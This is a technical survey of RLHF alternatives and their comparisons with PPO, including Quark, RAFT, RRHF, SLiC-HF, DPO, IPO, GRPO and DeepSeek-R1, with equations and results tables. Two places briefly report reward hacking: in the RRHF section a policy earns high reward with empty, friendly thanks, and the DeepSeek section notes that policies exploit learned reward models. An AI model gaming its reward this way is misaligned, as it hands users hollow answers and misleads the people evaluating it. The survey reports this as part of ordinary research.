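Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, wanted to stop GPT-2 from writing toxic, gloomy or repetitive text. They objected that PPO needs an additional model, "often doubling the number of learnable parameters", and special tricks to keep training stable. Their own method uses next-token prediction on the model's outputs:

1. The model continues a set of prompts, and a program scores the results.
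2. The program sorts all the outputs collected so far by score and divides them into equal groups, usually five. Each group has its own label, a special token.
3. The model trains to predict each output from the prompt and the label of its group.
4. In the next round, and in actual use, the model always receives the label of the best group.

With $c_k$ for the label of group $k$, training maximises

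$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c_k) - \beta \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, c_k)\big)\Big]$$

This penalty puts the reference model first, the opposite of the usual order in RLHF. It also covers the whole vocabulary at each position, whereas PPO's penalty uses only the token that the policy sampled.

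For toxicity, the reward came from Perspective, a commercial classifier. The original GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations of each harmless prompt, and for 52% of the prompts at least one was toxic. PPO cut this to 4.4% and Quark to 3.5%. Quark's text was also a little more natural, with a perplexity of 12.5 against PPO's 14.3. Perspective supplied both the reward and the test, so human ratings are a useful check. On these prompts, people rated Quark's output less toxic than PPO's as often as the reverse, but they rated Quark's more fluent more often than PPO's.

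Training on the best group alone lowered toxicity further, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the text became much less varied. Lu and colleagues suspected overfitting. Including the poor outputs in training evidently helped keep the text fluent and varied.

Lu and colleagues call Quark a reinforcement learning algorithm, which is fair because the model still learns from rewards for its own outputs. They used only automatic rewards and left human preferences to future work.

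*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) trains a model only on its best outputs. For each prompt in a batch of 2,048, the model generates up to 32 answers, and a reward model picks the best one. The model is trained on the chosen answers by supervised fine-tuning, and the process repeats with the next batch. Meta's rejection sampling for Llama 2, published three months later, works in much the same way.

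The repetition matters because each new round starts from a better model, while drawing more answers within a round soon adds little. If rewards have a fixed range, the most that best-of-n can add grows with $\sqrt{\log n}$, so going from 8 answers to 32 raises that limit by only 29%.

Dong and colleagues wrote that PPO's four networks impose "a heavy burden on the memory resource". Their method, RAFT, generates responses, scores them and trains the model in separate phases, so it can load one network at a time. They tested it on a 7B LLaMA model with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The average reward was 0.77 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.08 after PPO and 2.29 after RAFT. On 100 prompts, people preferred RAFT's answer 66 times and PPO's 14 times. Against a PPO run with a weaker KL penalty, RAFT's lead narrowed to 44 to 32.

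The comparison probably favours RAFT, because Dong and colleagues updated the entire network with RAFT but trained only a small set of added parameters with PPO, to fit it into memory. PPO's memory use is a disadvantage for anyone with the same hardware, but the comparison doesn't show which method is better when memory is plentiful.

### Ranking answers by their probability

Fine-tuning on only the best answer discards any information in the others. The next two methods also use the worse answers, by comparing the probabilities that the policy gives to each answer.

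Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, called PPO "sensitive to hyperparameters", meaning the settings that engineers choose by hand. Their method needs several answers to each prompt, which can come from the policy, other models or people. A reward model or a human labeller gives each answer $y_i$ a score $r_i$. The policy's own score for the answer is its average log-probability per token:

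$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Without the averaging, long answers would nearly always score below short ones, because every token adds a negative number. With $y_b$ for the answer with the highest reward, the loss is

$$L_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\, p_i - p_j) \;-\; \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{b,t} \mid x, y_{b,<t})$$

The first part of the loss compares every pair of answers. If the worse answer has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and the better one −1.2, the pair adds 0.2 to the loss. The pair adds nothing once the better answer has the higher average. The second part is supervised fine-tuning on the best answer. There is no KL penalty, since the policy doesn't generate any text during training.

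Yuan and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a 7B model already trained to follow instructions, again with Anthropic's data. People preferred RRHF's answers in 27% of comparisons and PPO's in 25%, and called the other 48% ties. This is a draw, although the researchers say RRHF outperformed PPO. Without the ranking part of the loss, the average reward fell from −1.03 to −1.14, so learning from the worse answers did help.

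The trained model's average reward was close to that of the best answer to each prompt in its training data (−1.02 against −0.95 in one setting). The quality of those answers therefore limited RRHF. To get past this limit, Yuan and colleagues had the policy generate new answers during training. The reward rose to 0.34, but the model was exploiting the reward model by answering with friendly, empty thanks and offers of help. Adding a KL penalty stopped this and gave a reward of −0.86, better than PPO's −1.03. But the penalty required a reference model and a KL coefficient, which Yuan and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

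Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, at Google, had a similar complaint: PPO has to generate text inside the training loop, and tuning it requires "niche expertise". Their loss for a better summary $y_w$, a worse one $y_l$ and a target text $y_{\text{target}}$ is

$$L_{\text{SLiC-HF}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

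The first part reaches zero only when the better summary's log-probability exceeds the worse one's by at least $\delta$. Zhao and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1, so the better summary has to be at least 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. The second part, weighted by $\lambda$, is supervised training on a human-written summary or on the model's own best sample. This training keeps the policy close to the supervised model without a second copy of the model in memory.

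SLiC-HF tested two versions of its method on the Reddit posts from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. The direct version trains directly on OpenAI's human comparisons. In the sample-and-rank version, the supervised model writes eight summaries of each post, and a ranking model trained on the human comparisons pairs better summaries with worse ones.

The direct version is almost as simple as fine-tuning, but its summaries kept getting longer during training. Zhao and colleagues had to use the ranking model to choose which checkpoint to keep, so the direct version didn't entirely remove the need for a learned judge. As scored by the ranking model, the direct version beat human-written summaries 83% of the time and the sample-and-rank version beat them 86% of the time. The supervised model beat them 45% of the time, rising to 65% after further fine-tuning on the best of eight samples. A ranking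 model tends to overrate summaries from models it helped to train, but people agreed about the order. When asked to choose among four summaries of each of 100 posts, they picked SLiC-HF's 73% of the time and the best-of-eight model's 5%.

### SLiC-HF against RLHF

Zhao and colleagues did not run PPO themselves. They compared their summaries with those that OpenAI had published from its 6.7B models, although their own model had only 770 million parameters. Three people judged each pair:

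| Google's model | OpenAI's model | Preference for Google's | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Supervised | 56% | 23.7 against 24.6 |
| SLiC-HF with a reward model | RLHF | 56% | 38.4 against 33.0 |
| SLiC-HF with a ranking model | RLHF | 66% | 36.9 against 33.0 |

Only the last result is statistically significant. The first row shows that Google's supervised model already had the same 56% as in the second row before either team used any human feedback, so SLiC-HF with an ordinary reward model gained about as much as PPO had.

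The ranking model reads both summaries together and matched human choices 73.2% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a model that scores each summary separately. It also had 11 billion parameters, more than OpenAI's reward model. SLiC-HF's summaries were longer than OpenAI's, and the two methods did about equally well among summaries of similar length. The small summarization model trained with SLiC-HF performed impressively in comparison with OpenAI's, but the two differed in too many other ways for the result to test SLiC-HF against PPO.

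### Deriving DPO

SLiC-HF's direct version already trained a policy on human comparisons without a reward model, but its loss was a practical choice. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) called RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure" and derived their loss from the RLHF objective.

They started from the 2019 formula for the best possible policy, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$. It is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, but solving it for the reward gives

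$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So if we know the best policy, we know the reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The next step is to put this into the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x)$$

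Both answers are to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$, the sum that nobody could compute, is the same for both and cancels. The chance that a person prefers $y_w$ then depends only on probabilities that the two language models can compute.

The last step is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximise the likelihood of people's choices, just as one would for a reward model. With $h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for the log-ratio of an answer, the loss on one comparison is

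$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta\, h_\theta(x,y)$ in place of the score. The policy therefore acts as its own reward model, and $\hat{r}$ is its implicit reward.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward has exactly one equivalent in this form, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. In the three-output example from the 2019 section, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and with $\beta = 1$ the best policy changed the outputs' probabilities from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. The implicit rewards are −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32, which are the original rewards minus 0.68, the logarithm of $Z$. The two sets of rewards are equivalent because subtracting the same amount from every reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the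 best policy.

### What an update does

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. The policy and the reference model start out identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted preference is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Later the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one, so the chosen answer has become 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start and the rejected one about a third as likely. The margin is now $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$, the predicted preference is 57%, and the loss is 0.55.

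The probabilities must change a lot to change the prediction slightly. A predicted preference of 90% would require the log-ratios to differ by 22. With a larger $\beta$, the policy can reach the same prediction while staying closer to the reference model.

The gradient of the loss on one comparison is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_l) - \hat{r}(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

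Training moves against the gradient, so the part in square brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front scales the size of this update. It is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.43 in the example above. It rises to 0.88 if the implicit reward is 2 higher for the rejected answer, and falls to 0.05 if the reward is 3 higher for the chosen answer. Training therefore gives the most weight to comparisons that the policy still gets wrong.

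This weighting seems to matter a great deal. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's without the weighting. Its summaries of the Reddit posts consisted mostly of the word "when". The method can lower the rejected answer's probability without limit, which also damages the model's ability to produce ordinary language.

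### The three experiments

The first experiment used a sentiment classifier as a known reward. GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and the classifier's scores determined which of two continuations was more positive. Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs with different methods and settings, and measured how much reward each policy earned at a given KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned the most at every divergence. It beat a version of PPO that was trained on the classifier's scores, although DPO was trained only on which continuation in each pair was more positive.

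A faulty reward model can't explain that, so PPO must have fallen short of the best policy for its own objective, as it had in Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 test. The size of DPO's advantage therefore depends on how well the researchers ran PPO, though they did tune it beyond the standard library version.

The second experiment used OpenAI's Reddit comparisons and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. It preferred DPO's summaries 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO got much worse, while DPO declined less. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

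Rafailov and colleagues then checked GPT-4 against human volunteers, who compared DPO's summaries with PPO's directly:

| Judge | Preference for DPO over PPO |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary covers the important points better | 47% |
| GPT-4, also asked to favour concise summaries | 54% |
| People | 58% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, roughly two times in three, but changing the wording of its instructions changed the winner. The main results use the second wording because it came closer to the human verdicts. That choice is reasonable, but since the result depends on the wording, the four-point gap between 61% and 57% is weak evidence. The human result is better evidence, though it rests on 272 responses and so has a margin of error of about six points either way.

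In the third experiment, Pythia-2.8B, another open model, was trained on Anthropic's 170,000 dialogues. No supervised model was available, so the reference model was Pythia fine-tuned on the preferred replies. GPT-4 compared each method's replies with the preferred ones in the dataset. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred replies, and it matched or beat taking the best of 128 samples.

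Rafailov and colleagues couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base Pythia model, so they had no proper PPO result to compare with and used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in. This may be a fairly demanding comparison, since best-of-n had clearly beaten PPO in WebGPT.

GPT-4's judgement may also be unreliable here. In one example, a user asks for help with an essay on the civil rights movement. The DPO model describes African Americans as the country's dominant ethnic group at the time, and continues until it reaches the length limit. GPT-4 prefers this response, for its greater detail, to a short reply asking what the essay is about.

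The experiments show that DPO could match PPO on models of up to 6B parameters with very little tuning. That was probably its main attraction for small research groups, whether or not it was better than PPO.

### What the equivalence assumes

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same best policy. The derivation assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) shows that the two methods still agree when preferences don't follow the model, provided that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward is finite. DPO's best policy is then the one that RLHF would reach with that reward, so an error in the preference model affects both methods.

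The other conditions are harder to meet. Each method has to reach its optimum, its networks have to be flexible enough to represent that optimum, and the comparisons have to cover the answers that the policy might give. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of those answers, so a reward model and a policy trained on the same comparisons can generalise differently to the rest. PPO also uses the reward model to score new answers throughout training, whereas DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO would generalise.

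### When a preference looks certain

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also found a case in which the KL penalty stops working. If everyone prefers answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry model can predict that 100% preference only if the gap between the two scores is infinite. The best policy then never gives answer B, however large the penalty's weight $\beta$ is.

Small samples make unanimous preferences look common, even if they are rare. If 80% of people prefer A, three people chosen at random will all pick A about half the time. With one labeller per comparison, as in most of the InstructGPT data, every observed preference is unanimous. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows, without reaching a minimum at any finite margin.

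RLHF has the same problem in theory, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the reward model protects it in practice. Researchers usually stop or restrain the reward model's training before its scores become extreme, so the gap between them stays finite and the KL penalty remains effective. DPO loses this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model. Stopping DPO early also helps, but Gheshlaghi Azar's team wanted an objective that didn't depend on early stopping.

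They began with a general objective, in which $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases and $y'$ is a comparison answer drawn from a fixed policy $\mu$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \mu}\Big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, $\Psi(q) = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$ converts each preference probability $q$ back into a difference in reward, and the objective is the same as that of RLHF and DPO. Because this function has no upper limit, raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds slightly more to the objective than raising it from 50% to 90%, a weighting that is hard to justify.

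Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the preference itself, $\Psi(q) = q$. A preference can't exceed 100%, so there is a limit to what the policy can gain by moving away from the reference model. With $h_\theta$ again for the log-ratio, the resulting loss is

$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \left(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO increases the difference between the log-ratios as much as it can, while IPO moves it toward a fixed value, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. In the worked example the difference was 3, so both methods would widen it. At 8, IPO would narrow it and DPO would keep widening it.

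If a reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 50% each, and people always prefer A, DPO raises A's probability to 100% for any $\beta$. IPO raises it to 99% with $\beta = 0.1$, 62% with $\beta = 1$ and 51% with $\beta = 10$.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with up to four possible actions and no language model. In one, the data were three comparisons: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. DPO gave A all the probability, however strong the penalty for moving away from the reference model, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. This confirms the mathematics, but it doesn't show that DPO's failure to respond to the penalty is a serious problem for a language model that trains for only a pass or two over its data.

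IPO also has weaknesses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that its fixed target may be too small to reverse the reference model's preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target raises the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's by a factor of about 150. If the reference model assigns the rejected answer 1,000 times the probability of the chosen one, the policy will still favour the rejected answer when the loss is zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, not each probability.

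### What each method needs

The table leaves out the optional KL penalties in RAFT and RRHF, which require a reference model. Any reward or ranking model also needs its own human judgements for training.

| Method | Networks for each update | Judge between or before updates | What the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network, reward model, reference model | None | New answers throughout training |
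| Quark | Policy, reference model | Scoring program | Its own outputs, good and bad, in rounds |
| RAFT | Policy | Reward model | The best of its own answers, in rounds |
| RRHF | Policy | Reward model or people | Ranked answers from any source |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank | Policy | Ranking or reward model | Pairs of the supervised model's answers, plus target texts |
| SLiC-HF, direct | Policy | Ranking model, to choose when to stop | Human comparisons, plus target texts |
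| DPO and IPO | Policy, reference model | None | Human comparisons |

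## What comparisons found, and the return of reinforcement learning, 2024–2026

DPO needs little more than the software for supervised fine-tuning, and it spread quickly through open models. Hugging Face released Zephyr β, a 7B chat model, in October 2023. The Allen Institute for AI followed in November with Tülu 2, whose largest version had 70 billion parameters. Both used supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, mostly on comparisons judged by GPT-4. The best-known commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, came from companies that used PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) set out to explain why PPO did well in products while DPO often led academic benchmarks.

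### PPO and DPO on dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B with both PPO and DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers won 42% of comparisons and DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties. They also tried iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new answers, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers. This narrowed PPO's lead to 36% against 28%.

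The gap was much larger in programming. A program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, so there was no reward model to exploit. The table gives results for Code Llama 34B. On APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels, a problem counts as solved if any of five programs is correct. On CodeContests, the model generates 1,000 programs for each problem, runs them on public tests and submits ten.

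| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

After DPO, the model wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved none of the CodeContests problems, down from 15% beforehand. This drop means that training broke down, and other settings might have prevented it. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. Code Llama 7B trained with PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the supervised model.

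PPO needed careful tuning too. With a batch size of 64, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than iterative DPO. Rescaling the advantages in each batch raised this to 38.1%, using larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised it to 44.4%. A team that ran PPO without these changes would have concluded that DPO was better at code. In dialogue, the same changes made little difference, and even the untuned PPO model scored higher than both DPO models on a separate reward model.

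Xu and colleagues also proved that every policy PPO can reach minimises DPO's loss, and so do some that PPO can't reach. In their example, the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each and never gives a third. The data contain one comparison, which favours the first answer over the second. DPO's loss is then lowest for any policy that never gives the second answer, including one that gives the third 90% of the time. PPO can't reach that policy because the KL penalty rules out any answer the reference model never gives. The proof depends on the third answer having zero probability under the reference model. If it had even a tiny probability, a reward model that overrated it enough could lead PPO to the same policy.

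### Algorithm, data and reward model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, varied one ingredient at a time. They started from the supervised version of Tülu 2 13B and tested every model on 11 benchmarks. For the comparison of algorithms, they used five datasets of at most 60,908 comparisons each. DPO trained on the comparisons directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same comparisons and wrote new answers to the same prompts. The starting model averaged 56.8:

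| Dataset | Source of the judgements | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteers using chatbots | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | A language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Changing the dataset made a much larger difference, with DPO's results varying by 6.3 points. Larger datasets weren't reliably better. In a wider test of 14 datasets, about 9,000 comparisons from HelpSteer gave nearly the same average score as 158,000 from Anthropic. HelpSteer and the best version of UltraFeedback both have separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, which Ivison and colleagues averaged to decide which answer was better.

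PPO's models averaged 2.3 points higher than DPO's on safety, but nearly all of that gain came from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. The 2.9-point gain in coding is more convincing because PPO was ahead on all five datasets. PPO's models averaged 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. They were far more likely than DPO's to work through maths problems step by step, which may explain some of their improvement in reasoning.

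Better reward models did little to improve PPO's results. Replacing the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback with a 70B one nearly doubled the gain from best-of-n sampling, from 5.8 points to 10.3, but raised the average score after PPO only from 62.2 to 62.8. Most of that improvement was in grade-school maths, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. A 13B reward model trained on a mixture of datasets scored highest on RewardBench, a test of reward models, but led to the lowest PPO average of the four reward models tested.

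For a general chat model of this size, the choice of preference comparisons mattered most, and PPO added a small but fairly consistent improvement. Xu's programming results suggest that the gain can be much larger when the task is hard and the reward is accurate.

### New answers and bad answers

PPO differs from DPO in more than one way, so a win for PPO doesn't show which difference matters. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, sorted methods by whether they train on the policy's own new answers and whether they actively push down the probability of poor ones:

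| | Only raises good answers | Also lowers poor answers |
|---|---|---|
| New answers from the policy | RAFT | PPO, REINFORCE |
| Fixed dataset | Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers | DPO, IPO |

"Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data" (2024) compared representative methods on toy problems, artificial language tasks and two public preference datasets. Some methods trained on responses sampled from the current model, and some explicitly lowered the probability of dispreferred responses. Either feature generally improved on supervised training with a fixed dataset, and combining the two improved results further.

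The advantage was largest when the reference model seldom wrote the best answers. Suppose people prefer answers of about 20 words, but the reference model usually writes about 100. A fixed dataset of its answers might contain nothing shorter than 70 words. A policy that samples new answers as it trains can move to 70 words, then find 50-word answers among its new samples, and continue toward 20. If the reference model already writes good answers often, supervised training on a fixed dataset can be enough.

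Tajwar and colleagues attribute the speed of this shift to the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised training has to spread probability over all the good answers in the data, while reinforcement learning and some versions of DPO can concentrate it on a few, which moves probability away from bad answers faster.

Safety experiments by Xu and colleagues support the view that new answers matter. The team trained Llama 2 7B to put safety before helpfulness, starting from a model fine-tuned on safe replies. After DPO on the existing comparisons, the model gave safe answers 72% of the time. Using new answers from the starting model, labelled by a reward model, raised this to 87%, and a second round raised it to 99.7%, about the same as PPO. But a separate model that measured helpfulness scored iterative DPO's answers well below PPO's, so sampling new answers did not remove every difference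 between the methods.

### Why a reward model can help without adding information

These results are puzzling because training directly on the original comparisons should work at least as well. The reward model that labels the new answers has learned only from those comparisons, so it can't add information about what people prefer and may lose some.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that the two methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions similar to those DPO's derivation assumes. They then tested the result in practice with Pythia models on the Reddit summaries.

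The offline and online versions both used DPO's loss and the same settings, to make the comparison fair. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a training pair. The policy and the reward model started from the same supervised model, and GPT-4o judged the results. The online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with less training data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, with no further human labels.

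Since both versions used the same loss, the difference can't come from PPO itself. Swamy and colleagues considered several other explanations:

- DPO may do a worse job of keeping the policy near the reference model when the data cover few of the possible answers. This probably contributes, but the gap appeared even though both versions had the same constraint.
- Extra samples may make a good policy easier to find, even if they contain no new information. To test this, the researchers added prompts until the online version had nearly three times as much data, but its win rate barely changed.
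- Reward models may make better use of varied data. When all the comparisons came from the supervised model alone, online training still improved the offline DPO policy.
- Reward models may generalise better to unfamiliar answers. They did choose better summaries in best-of-n sampling than the implicit rewards of DPO models. But they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons from the original data, which this explanation leaves unexplained.

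Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In their example of a maze, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every point. Limited data may therefore be enough to learn the reward but not the policy. Reinforcement learning then uses computation to find a policy that does well on this simple reward, while DPO has to learn the policy directly from the comparisons.

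DPO doesn't avoid this difficulty by treating the policy as a reward model, because a policy has to choose each token before it knows how the text will end. If we leave out the reference model and set $\beta$ to 1, the best policy scores token $a$ after text $s$ by

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} e^{r(y)}$$

and the probability of the token is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B. The two possible answers that begin with A have rewards of 2 and 0, and the two that begin with B both have a reward of 1. Then $e^Q$ is $e^2 + 1 = 8.39$ for A and $2e = 5.44$ for B, so the policy should begin with A 61% of the time. A reward model needs only the score of each finished answer. The policy has to combine the scores of all possible endings, and real answers have far more than two.

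If this explanation is right, online training shouldn't help when writing a good summary is as easy as judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, where online training added only about one percentage point. They then used ROUGE-L as the reward. Computing it requires knowing the words of a reference summary, and anyone who knows those words can write the best summary as easily as recognise it. Online training gave no benefit, even though the policy could still improve, since more offline training raised its score slightly.

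The experiments fit the explanation but don't prove it. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement. The reward model in the ROUGE-L experiment wasn't given the reference summary, so it may have been too inaccurate to help. All the experiments involved summarisation. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. They expected the advantage of online training to grow on long tasks that require planning. Xu's programming results fit that expectation, although those experiments used tests instead of a learned reward.

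### Reinforcement learning without a value network

If the benefit comes from scoring new answers, a simpler algorithm than PPO might provide it. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) argued for returning to REINFORCE. Ahmadian and colleagues thought much of PPO's machinery for controlling noisy updates was unnecessary because a pretrained and fine-tuned language model already writes reasonable answers. Tajwar and colleagues mostly agreed, but found that PPO works better than REINFORCE when training reuses the same answers for several updates.

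REINFORCE still needs a baseline, and a cheap way to get one is to sample several answers to the same prompt. In the leave-one-out version, known as RLOO, the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others. With $k$ answers and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, so the expected update stays the same.

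Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for a mathematics model, compares each answer with the average of the entire group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}$$

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update, but every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The table works through two groups of four answers. In the first, a program gives one point for a correct answer. In the second, a reward model thinks that one answer is very slightly better than the others:

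| | Answer 1 | Answers 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, first group | 1 | 0 |
| RLOO advantage | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| GRPO advantage | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Rewards, second group | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| RLOO advantage | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| GRPO advantage | 1.73 | −0.58 |

In the first group, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73. The second group gets the same advantages, although the difference in reward is a tenth as large. GRPO therefore magnifies small differences, which may just be errors in a reward model. If all four rewards are equal, both methods give every answer an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. Prompts that are far too easy or too hard therefore waste computation.

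In *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert attributes the appeal of these methods to their simplicity and lower memory use. With 7B networks, removing the value network cuts PPO's memory use from 252 GB to 140 GB. Also replacing the reward model with a program reduces the total to the same amount as DPO. Training still requires generating several answers to every prompt.

### DeepSeek-R1 and answers that a program can check

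In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. This resembles the earlier use of BLEU and ROUGE, but those metrics only measured similarity to a reference, whereas RLVR checks whether the answer is correct, however the model reached it. Tülu 3 included an RLVR stage in November 2024. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that its o1 model became more accurate at competition mathematics as the computation used for reinforcement learning increased.

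DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in January 2025. It first applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model, with no supervised fine-tuning, producing R1-Zero. The rewards came from rules that checked the final answer and its format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this work because it had found that a policy could exploit them during large-scale training. In 2015, REINFORCE had failed when training began with a randomly initialized model, because the model never wrote anything worth rewarding. A large pretrained model already solves some problems, so reinforcement learning has correct answers to reinforce.

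R1 itself took four further stages, as Lambert summarises them:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on selected answers from the resulting model.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning.

In the last stage, DeepSeek used reward models to capture human preferences on general requests that have no single correct answer, so RLVR replaced the learned reward for only part of the training.

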